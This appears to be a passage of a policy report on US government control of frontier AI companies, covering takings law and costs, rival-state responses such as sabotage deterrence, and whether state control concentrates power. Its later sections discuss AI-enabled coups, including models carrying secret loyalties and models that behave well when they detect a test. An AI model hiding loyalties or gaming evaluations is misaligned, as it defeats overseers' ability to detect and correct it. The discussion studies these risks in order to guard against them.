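The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts generally define just compensation as the property's fair market value on the date of the taking, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The rule covers trade secrets as well as buildings, so it would probably cover model weights. It also applies to temporary seizures. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay part of the operating losses of a coal mine it had taken over during a wartime strike.

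So Ackerman's plan to give the owners nothing would fail unless the courts changed the rule or the companies were already worthless. Sanders's bill instead calls the transfer a tax, which is not normally a taking. Opponents would say that demanding half of a company's stock is still a taking. They could also cite the constitutional rule that direct taxes other than income taxes must be divided among the states in proportion to population, which a tax on a few companies would not be. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how far Congress can tax property that has produced no income for its owner.

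Current valuations give a rough idea of what a takeover would cost. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion during trading on December 3.

| | 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $43 billion | $426 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, December 3, 2026 | $82 billion | $815 billion | $1.63 trillion |
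| Both | $124 billion | $1.24 trillion | $2.48 trillion |

Buying both companies would cost more than a third of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends in a year. The real price could be well above the table's figure, because OpenAI's valuation is nine months old and a buyer who wants control usually pays more than the market price.

The cost of a takeover would depend heavily on its date. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25, which valued the company at about $985 billion, and reached $122.18 on December 3. Half the company would have cost $493 billion at the lower price and $815 billion at the higher one. A capability jump, the event most likely to frighten officials into a takeover, would probably raise the price further. An event that also frightened investors, such as a serious accident, could make a takeover cheaper.

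Controlling a company costs the government far less than taking ownership of it. When a rule lowers a company's value without taking its property, courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and the owner usually loses. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an appeals court awarded no compensation to a gun importer after officials withdrew its import permits. A claim by Anthropic for the 18 days of sales it lost in June would probably also have failed.

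To make a purchase, the president would need an appropriation from Congress, which was struggling to pass even the ordinary ones. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that stopgap funding runs out on December 11 and that the White House has asked for an extension to March 31. The request includes more than $20 billion for submarines, and half of Anthropic would cost about 40 times that amount. A seizure under a valid law might delay payment, because owners could sue afterward and a standing federal fund pays court judgments. But Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because only Congress can pay for one.

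Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3. Some of them favor public ownership, but they may not want to give a $1 trillion stake to a president they oppose.

### Shares instead of seizure

The Trump administration has acquired shares in private companies without asking Congress for new money. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses the Cato Institute's count. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals in an analysis republished by Mint, including some for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. One estimate puts the spending at around $30 billion, about a quarter of what 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would cost.

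In August 2025, the US government acquired 9.9% of Intel's shares, paying with $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised the company. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion. But the government gained little formal power over Intel, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, which draws on the company's filing. The rights the government receives vary considerably between deals.

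| Company | What the government holds | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | Collect gains. It has no board seat, governance rights or information rights |
| MP Materials, a rare-earths producer | Preferred stock and a warrant, about 15% if converted | Become a large shareholder |
| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5% | Buy shares later |
| US Steel | A golden share | Veto some corporate decisions |

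Only the government's golden share in US Steel gives officials a direct veto. The government would need similar terms to influence which models an AI company released.

Altman's reported idea of giving the government 5% of OpenAI would transfer about $43 billion in value. Because the shares would be a gift, the government would not need an appropriation to buy them or owe compensation for them. Officials would still need legal authority to accept and hold the shares, and neither this plan nor Sanders's had a clear legal mechanism in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Federal law requires specific authorization from Congress before an agency acquires a corporation to act as a government agency. That requirement would not apply to a small passive holding, but it might apply to a majority stake used to run the company.

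The courts have said little about such deals. A large AIG shareholder sued over the government's 79.9% stake, and in 2015 a federal judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had lacked the power to demand it. He awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. Two years later an appeals court threw out the case because the claim belonged to AIG, leaving the question of the Fed's authority undecided. A healthy company's shareholders would have real losses to claim, unless its board had agreed to the deal.

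Nvidia may be the next test. Trump told CNBC on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take one. On December 1 Semafor reported that he was seriously considering a stake but had not raised the idea with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no federal chip grants to convert into shares. The government would have to pay or offer something else that Nvidia wants. Export licenses for China are an obvious option, but trading them for shares would look very much like selling permission to export.

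Trump's personal ties to Nvidia are another complication. He owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of its stock, and he had just helped Jensen Huang get his job back after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The White House says outside institutions manage Trump's investments independently. Democrats in Congress have already asked for documents about several of the earlier stakes.

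### Staff, foreign owners and the courts

Even a lawful and fully funded takeover could not make the researchers stay. Orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act cannot cover employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. Congress could draft people into military service, but conscripted researchers might produce few good ideas. Higher pay would work better, though it would add to a cost that Congress had already found hard to accept.

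A takeover would also not give the government everything it needed. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so officials would need agreements with those companies, or orders against them. Some servers and customers are in other countries, where an American seizure order has no force.

Foreign owners would complicate a takeover politically and legally. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. They could demand compensation in American courts, and some foreign investors could bring claims under investment treaties. Some of their governments are allies whose help the United States needs on chips and export controls. At home, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its public offering for ordinary investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many of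 those investors are voters who would lose money directly in a confiscation.

Several legal questions could be answered before any takeover. If the full appeals court in Washington reheard Anthropic's case, it would have to decide whether a company's safety limits can count as a security risk. The next renewal of the Defense Production Act could state whether officials may order a company to change a model or its terms of use. If the Commerce Department published the legal basis for the June directive, other developers would know which of their models it could reach. It is harder to settle in advance whether a president may seize an AI company without a statute authorizing it, because courts rule on actual disputes. Congress could settle most of that question by passing a law that grants the power, with a procedure and a way to pay, or forbids it.

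## Whether rival states would mobilize in response

Congress and the courts can limit what a US president does to an AI company, but they can't limit how Beijing reacts to the company's models. If a jump in capability by American companies alarmed other governments, they might speed up, fund or centralize their own AI work, or try to slow American progress. Some writers expect this mobilization to prevent any company or country from getting far ahead. Others expect it to come too late, or to make the race more dangerous.

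### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known American plan for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its 2024 report asked Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, which it compared to the Manhattan Project. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating, which would put those orders ahead of almost all others. Because the companies would have stayed private, the plan resembled the Apollo program more than the Manhattan Project.

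That December, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the proposal had not yet had much influence on US policy, and that most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, not a race to superintelligence. Congress has still not created the program. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science with the Energy Department's computers and data.

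The Trump administration has adopted the language of an AI race more than the policy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that he has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China, which a government set on winning at any cost would be unlikely to do.

### Why a race might defeat itself

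Katzke (who also co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*) and Futerman reason from two assumptions behind the race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished, because afterward would be too late. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each has a problem:

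- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people it would need.
- China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Spying makes this worse, because the American lead would disappear if Chinese spies could steal the model, and China would be more tempted to attack if they couldn't. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Finally, the few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

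The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but it applies less to those who expect AI to bring a large, though not decisive, advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states can probably keep up if progress is gradual, and 2026 has so far looked closer to that gradual case.

They conclude that the superpowers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The payoffs below are for one state and are adapted from theirs, with numbers that are only illustrative.

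| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because the gain from restraint is so large, inspectors would not have to be very reliable.

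But another example in the same paper requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The table requires less trust because it makes winning alone a poor result, whereas the example makes it as good as mutual restraint. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends heavily on how much leaders think they would gain by winning.

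Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The practical difficulty is checking compliance. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by the size of its data centers. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because AI companies now sell the same kinds of model that they use to speed up their own research. Inspectors would need to know what a data center was doing as well as how big it was.

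### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject an American Manhattan Project, because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who warned in November that superintelligence was arriving. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe a system of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works as follows:

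1. A state sees that a rival is trying to gain sole control of far superior AI.
2. It expects the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the system, and either could end its independence.
3. It threatens to disable the project. It could start with spies or hackers who quietly spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally use missiles.
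4. The rival expects this and does not make the attempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that rival states will by default deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Barnett and Scher agree that this may be the default, but add that it would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's work.

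Many critics doubt that states could detect a superintelligence project in time to act, because AI improves in steps that are harder to recognize than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* which step would justify an attack if American companies approached superintelligence gradually. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies who count chips can miss better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. A large purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service could also be mistaken for a superintelligence project and provoke an attack.

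Another objection is that a rival might see the project and still be unable to stop it. Companies can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere. Attacking them could also start a war, so the threat might not be believable. Three researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, criticized the plan and noted that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it has little reason to stop. One of them later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons.

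Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the critics expect red lines to be too precise. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might draw a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They name one red line, the point at which a large number of AI systems do all the research on their successors without human involvement. They add that even a state that ignored the threat would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow it down.

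A vague threat can probably slow a rival. A red line against using AI systems for research is less convincing, because those systems look much like ones serving customers to anyone who can see only the building and its power lines. Spies would need access to the company itself to tell them apart.

The remedies also conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, as some Cold War measures did for nuclear forces. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if spies and hackers could no longer get into AI projects, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

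### When rivals have no time

Rival states might not have time for sabotage or bargaining if the leader moved quickly and secretly enough. Suppose a country trails by four months and the leading company privately uses a model that makes its research ten times as fast. In three months, the company makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, while the rival makes three months of progress, so the gap grows from four months to 31.

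A rival state must notice, decide and act before the gap becomes too large. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, treats this as a requirement for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*. One MIRI researcher thinks fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years. A government could launch a prepared cyberattack within days, but it might take much longer to decide to risk a war.

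It would be hard to keep the project secret but much easier to hide how good its best model is, as the delay in announcing the cryptography findings suggests.

Fear of missing such a jump could also make a government attack early. Arnold describes how each side might strike first, reasoning that the other would do so if it suspected a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research. They think that could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. On this view, a hidden jump would avoid the war that a visible one could provoke, but it would leave the leader unchecked.

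### How Beijing has reacted

China responded to earlier American advances mostly by spending and planning. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". But Beijing had already published Made in China 2025, an ambitious plan for high-tech industry, in 2015. AlphaGo probably increased support for officials who wanted an AI plan, much as Sputnik helped Americans who already wanted more money for education.

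American chip controls are a better test because they harmed China directly. After Washington restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, Beijing limited exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. In 2024 it launched the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The first two phases came before the controls, so this was another case of a government speeding up what it was already doing. Trying to hold a rival back can therefore make it mobilize, though the controls may still slow it down more than the extra spending helps.

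Mythos Preview could have been a stronger shock, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using it against Chinese networks, but no public Chinese crash program is known to have followed. Six months after Anthropic announced the model, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, though they limit this finding to China's public behavior. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A government that feared American hacking might well respond in secret, so public calm is only moderate evidence that China has not mobilized.

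Beijing could also mobilize its companies without announcing it. Arnold notes that Chinese companies must help the government when it asks. State-linked investors hold 1% golden shares in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies. In 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market debut days before it was due, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them. But the government has not merged the country's AI developers, and several still compete with one another.

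### What the talks produced

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI safety. The White House promised a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

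The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

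VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less formal, and neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance.

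It also does not limit the race itself, since an army could keep people in charge of every weapon while companies built superintelligence as fast as they could. Bessent said the United States would go on restricting advanced chips, although it licenses some sales, and Trump told an economic summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The talks show that the two governments can discuss dangers they both fear, but they are not yet evidence that a visible jump leads rivals to bargain over the pace of development.

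### Allies after the June cut-off

The June directive targeted foreigners in general, so it also affected America's allies. Because Anthropic did not offer its models in China, most of the foreign customers who lost access were presumably in friendly countries. The directive gave European officials who wanted independence from American technology a very strong argument.

But Europe's main plans came before the cut-off. In February 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centers. Switzerland had released its public model Apertus by the end of that year, and India had approved its computing subsidies in 2024. The June order may have made these projects more popular, but it cannot have caused them. The 18-day interruption would count as a cause of mobilization if governments had increased budgets or moved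 public contracts away from American models because of it.

Money limits what allies can do on their own. The €20 billion fund is about 3% of what five American technology companies expected to spend in 2026 alone. Its data centers would probably also use American chips, which Washington can restrict too. Businesses can protect themselves more cheaply by running an open-weight model on their own servers, where no foreign government can switch it off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a cut-off meant to protect an American lead could give Chinese developers more influence in allied countries before it gave Europe a frontier company.

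Allies could also join a mobilization against the leading country. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated AI research would worry America's allies as well as its rivals, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Some allies could put pressure on the United States, because American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But Taiwan would be in a weak position to do so, since Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a war over the island more likely.

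### Power among states and power at home

If rivals mobilized, no single country might dominate AI, but each government might gain more power over its own companies and citizens. Suppose four American companies each have 20% of the world's frontier AI capability and four Chinese companies each have 5%. China then mobilizes and catches up, and each government merges its companies into one project. America's share falls from 80% to 50%, so power is more evenly spread among states. But the largest share held by any single company or project rises from 20% to 50%.

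The effects differ with the way rivals respond:

| Rival's response | Power among states | State power at home |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Spreads if the rival catches up | Grows where governments fund and direct the companies |
| Sabotage | The leader's advantage shrinks | Grows as security agencies guard the labs |
| Bargain | The existing balance mostly holds | Grows somewhat, because each state must inspect its own companies |
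| No response in time | Gathers in the leading country | Depends on whether officials or executives control the leading model |

The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, and both governments kept the weapons, and much of the knowledge behind them, firmly under state control. AI could turn out differently, because a government can fund a race among several private companies, as China appears to be doing.

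Two measurements after the next large jump would help show which effect is larger. One is how far the second country's best models lag behind the leader's on the same tests, before and after the second country mobilizes. The other is how many developers in each country can still refuse a government demand and stay in business. If the lag shrank and the number of independent developers held steady, mobilization would have spread power. If the lag shrank while each country went from several developers to one, power would have spread between governments but become more concentrated within each country, and people would have to decide which change mattered more.

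Secrecy could make both measurements unreliable, since a country that hid its best models would seem further behind than it was. A US-China agreement to inspect each other's largest data centers would help outsiders measure the gap between the two countries. But inspections would reveal little about whether a company could refuse its own government, and the governments would have no reason to disclose that.

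## Whether state control reduces the concentration of power or moves it

When a government takes control of an AI company, the executives lose power and officials gain it. This makes unchecked power less likely only if the officials face stronger checks than the executives did. Supporters of state control often assume officials do, because a government answers to voters. Critics reply that a government already has an army, police and spies, and that nobody outside it could resist it if it also had the most capable AI.

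### One project or several

The most direct comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Forethought expects the US government to work closely with developers however many there are, so the paper compares a single project with several supervised ones. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power.

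Merging the companies would put all their chips and researchers under one management. It would also remove the outsiders best placed to catch wrongdoing. An engineer at Google can judge whether OpenAI's account of a model is believable, and Google has a commercial reason to speak up if it isn't. Competing companies also have to convince customers that their models serve the customer, not the developer.

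Competition also gives the public access to better AI, because a company that kept its best model to itself would lose sales to a rival. A single project could hold its best model back for years. Forethought expects advanced AI to let people do things they never could before, so a wide gap between the project's models and those available to everyone else would leave most people with much less power.

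A single project would also be closer to the president. Officials have limited time, so they can supervise each of five developers only loosely. If there were only one project, it would probably become closely tied to the government. The project would gain access to resources that no AI company has, and each side would become less able to refuse the other.

Good design could reduce these effects. Many private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because officials can repeal a rule, whereas a company with rivals must keep selling good products to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own limits.

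This argument is weaker if one company would pull far ahead anyway. Forethought doubts that cost alone will force the industry down to one developer. If an AGI system cost $100 billion to develop and earned $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. If it earned $150 billion, they would each lose $25 billion. The example overstates how easily two developers could both profit, because competition would lower their prices and leave less revenue to split. Forethought's other reasons are that antitrust law discourages monopolies and that competition may produce enough new ideas to justify the duplicated spending.

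The main benefit of a single project is that American companies would stop racing one another. Forethought thinks regulation could achieve much of this, and notes that companies also compete to look responsible. But by December 2026 Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI, so this alternative did not exist. That is a good reason to doubt Forethought's verdict, though the government that failed to regulate several companies would also run the single project. Forethought similarly argues that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government, and thinks doing either one well matters more than the number of projects.

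The verdict also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for a developer that could stop development. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralized power, accepts that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

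### How a head of state could use obedient AI

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police officers held back, and legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. People who try to seize power usually need thousands of others to cooperate, and those people can refuse.

AI could remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The group might be company leaders, military officers, or a head of state and a few aides.

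The first is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. A president could replace intelligence analysts, police investigators, prosecutors and eventually soldiers with AI. Each replacement might look like a way to save money, and none would look like a coup on its own. But officials can resist an illegal order by resigning, leaking it or working slowly, and an AI system built to obey would do none of these. Bostrom likewise thinks that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military force, and that this could lend itself to coups.

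Another risk is a secret loyalty, meaning that a model appears to serve everyone but advances one person's interests when it matters. Someone with access to the model's training could insert the loyalty, and a model that helps build its successors might pass it on. If the government then used those models in the armed forces, it would be arming whoever they were loyal to. Forethought thinks a single project could probably hide such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could find it.

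State control could concentrate power by giving a leader's staff exclusive access to a far better model than anyone else has. They could use it to plan, hack opponents or design weapons, while courts, legislators and journalists would have nothing comparable. Competing companies make this harder because they have a reason to sell their best models, while a single project has none.

Company leaders could use all three methods, so the danger exists even without state control. But an executive would have to hide the plan from the government, whereas a president already commands the armed forces and can give many of the necessary orders openly. A president also has lawful reasons to want AI that obeys, which makes a disloyal purpose harder to spot.

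The paper's scenarios depend on AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do, and no government had anything like that in 2026. Surveillance, propaganda and hacking need fewer machines than an army does, so a leader could probably automate them earlier. A leader with only those tools would still need soldiers to put down a revolt.

### Why officials might be easier to check than executives

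The Constitution limits what the government can do to people far more than it limits what private companies can do. A government agency that refused to let the president's critics use its AI model would probably violate the First Amendment, while a company can generally choose its customers. Voters can also remove a president, who may serve only two terms, but a founder whose shares carry extra votes can stay in charge of a company for life.

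American courts and legislatures have enforced these limits even in wartime. The Supreme Court made Truman give back the steel mills, and Congress refused to let the postmaster general keep control of the telephone system. In 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech.

Checks inside AI companies have a worse record. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, but that commercial pressure changed both companies. They think public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profits.

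The argument is convincing for ordinary government business but less so for secret military work, where the checks have been weaker. According to Bostrom, only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and they learned very little about it. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not hear of it until Roosevelt died. Judges also defer more to the government when it cites national security, as Anthropic found in the Washington appeals court.

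Comparing a president with a chief executive also leaves out the checks that are lost when the government takes over a company. The government is the strongest outside check on a chief executive because it can investigate, fine or prosecute the company. After a takeover, only checks inside the government remain. Elections and courts would have to restrain the president without help from a separate company that could refuse, sue or tell the public, all of which Anthropic did in 2026.

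State control looks more justified as a check on AI executives if the government can no longer regulate them. In 2026 the US government could still shut down a company's models in an afternoon, so the case for taking over the companies to check their leaders was weak. It would become stronger if a company's private models put it so far ahead that officials could no longer understand or stop what it was doing.

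### Safeguards for a centralized project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but proposes measures to limit the damage if it does. She focuses mainly on loss of control and misuse, and leaves concentrated power out of scope, though she says it deserves serious attention. Several of her measures would still restrain officials.

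Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal power over the project. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The project could not start a larger training run, or begin using a new model internally, until a supermajority of the board agreed. She bases the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation. No more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but she wants her board's recommendations to be binding.

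A board's independence depends on its members' job security. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body she models her board on, and Hanson said the president had given no cause. Her board would also judge only technical safety, leaving decisions about strategic use to policy officials, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. But a technically safe AI model can still help a president spy on opponents. To prevent that, the board or some other body would also need a say over how models are used.

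Audits have a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, and points out that the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year. The Pentagon must publish each report within 60 days, with secret material removed. Reports every six months would be infrequent for a project whose models may improve every few weeks. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's.

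Her proposals for staff may be more useful against abuse. Any engineer could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. Staff could also object to a decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and an independent panel would have to resolve the dispute. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. That is hard to prove for a risk that may never materialize, but an illegal order is easier to describe. Staff can report only what they see, however, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were building.

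Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project, which might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Such a plan could work against a rogue director, but if the president were involved, it would require officers to disobey their commander in chief.

Congress has closely overseen a secret program before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five of each from one party, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". A similar committee could oversee an AI project, with its own technical staff and access to the project's best model. Without that model, legislators might not be able to check what the project told them.

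Allies could share authority over the project, though in Belfield's version the United States would make the final decisions. A right for allies to switch off data centers would constrain the United States more, but it would be much harder to obtain.

Forethought's safeguards are meant to keep outsiders strong. In one design, the project would only pre-train models (the first and most expensive stage of training) and test their safety, while several companies would adapt them and sell access. Forethought also suggests rules for a leading private company, such as making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, rivals would be about a year behind. If AI sped that growth up tenfold, they would be only five weeks behind,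 although the gap in capability would be the same. The rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage even when progress is very fast. But it would weaken security, because every buyer would have a copy of the weights that spies could steal.

Another safeguard would be to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and a government that replaced them with AI could give the AI the same duty. This deals directly with the loss of human cooperation, but it has several weaknesses:

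- Lawyers often disagree about what is legal. A system that waited for a court would be useless in combat, and one that accepted the government's own legal opinion would rarely refuse.
- Whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, so outsiders would have to test each new version.
- Tests may miss a hidden loyalty, because a model can behave well when it detects a test.
- The government may not want such systems, since the Pentagon has already used Claude's refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk.

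A law could give suppliers some protection by defining which refusals the government must accept, such as a model's refusal to help suppress votes, spy on legislators without a warrant or build a hidden loyalty into a successor model.

Most of these safeguards depend on the president's cooperation, or on officials whom the president can dismiss. Forethought's proposals for spreading access depend less on the president's cooperation once several companies hold strong models, because a government can't easily take back a capability that many people already have. The proposals would also be easiest to adopt before a project existed, while the companies were still independent.

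### A worked estimate

A simple calculation can show how much safer the state would have to be for state control to help. It assumes that a company makes a large, visible jump and that private and state concentration of power cannot both happen. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Who ends up with unchecked power | Without state control | With state control |
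|---|---|---|
| A few companies or their leaders | 20% | 4% |
| A government or a faction within it | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 25% | 19% |

State control cuts the private risk by 16 points and adds 10 points of state risk, so the total falls by 6 points, from 25% to 19%. If the government takes control after half of the visible jumps in AI capability, the overall chance of concentrated power is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 19% = 22%.

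If the state risk under control rises from 15% to 25%, the total with control becomes 29%, and the overall chance becomes 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 29% = 27%. State control then increases the total risk, even though it still removes four-fifths of the private risk.

In general, let *P*₀ and *S*₀ be the private and state risks without control, *P*₁ and *S*₁ the same risks with control, and *c* the chance that the government takes control. The overall chance is:

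(1 − *c*)(*P*₀ + *S*₀) + *c*(*P*₁ + *S*₁)

Control lowers this total only if *P*₁ + *S*₁ is less than *P*₀ + *S*₀, so *S*₁ must be below *P*₀ + *S*₀ − *P*₁. With these figures, that is 20% + 5% − 4% = 21%. The value of *c* affects how much control helps or hurts, but not whether it helps or hurts.

The calculation also treats a dictatorship run by a company and one run by a state as equally bad. If the state version is *w* times as bad, control helps only if *w* × 10 is less than 16, so *w* must be below 1.6. Someone who thinks a state dictatorship is twice as bad, perhaps because it would be harder to overthrow, should oppose control even with the 15% figure.

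Forethought essentially argues that *S*₁ is high and that good regulation could lower *P*₀ without a merger. Schneier argues that *P*₀ is high and that public control could keep *S*₁ low. The safeguards are meant to lower *S*₁, but a board whose members the president can dismiss would probably lower it only a little.

### When officials and executives share control

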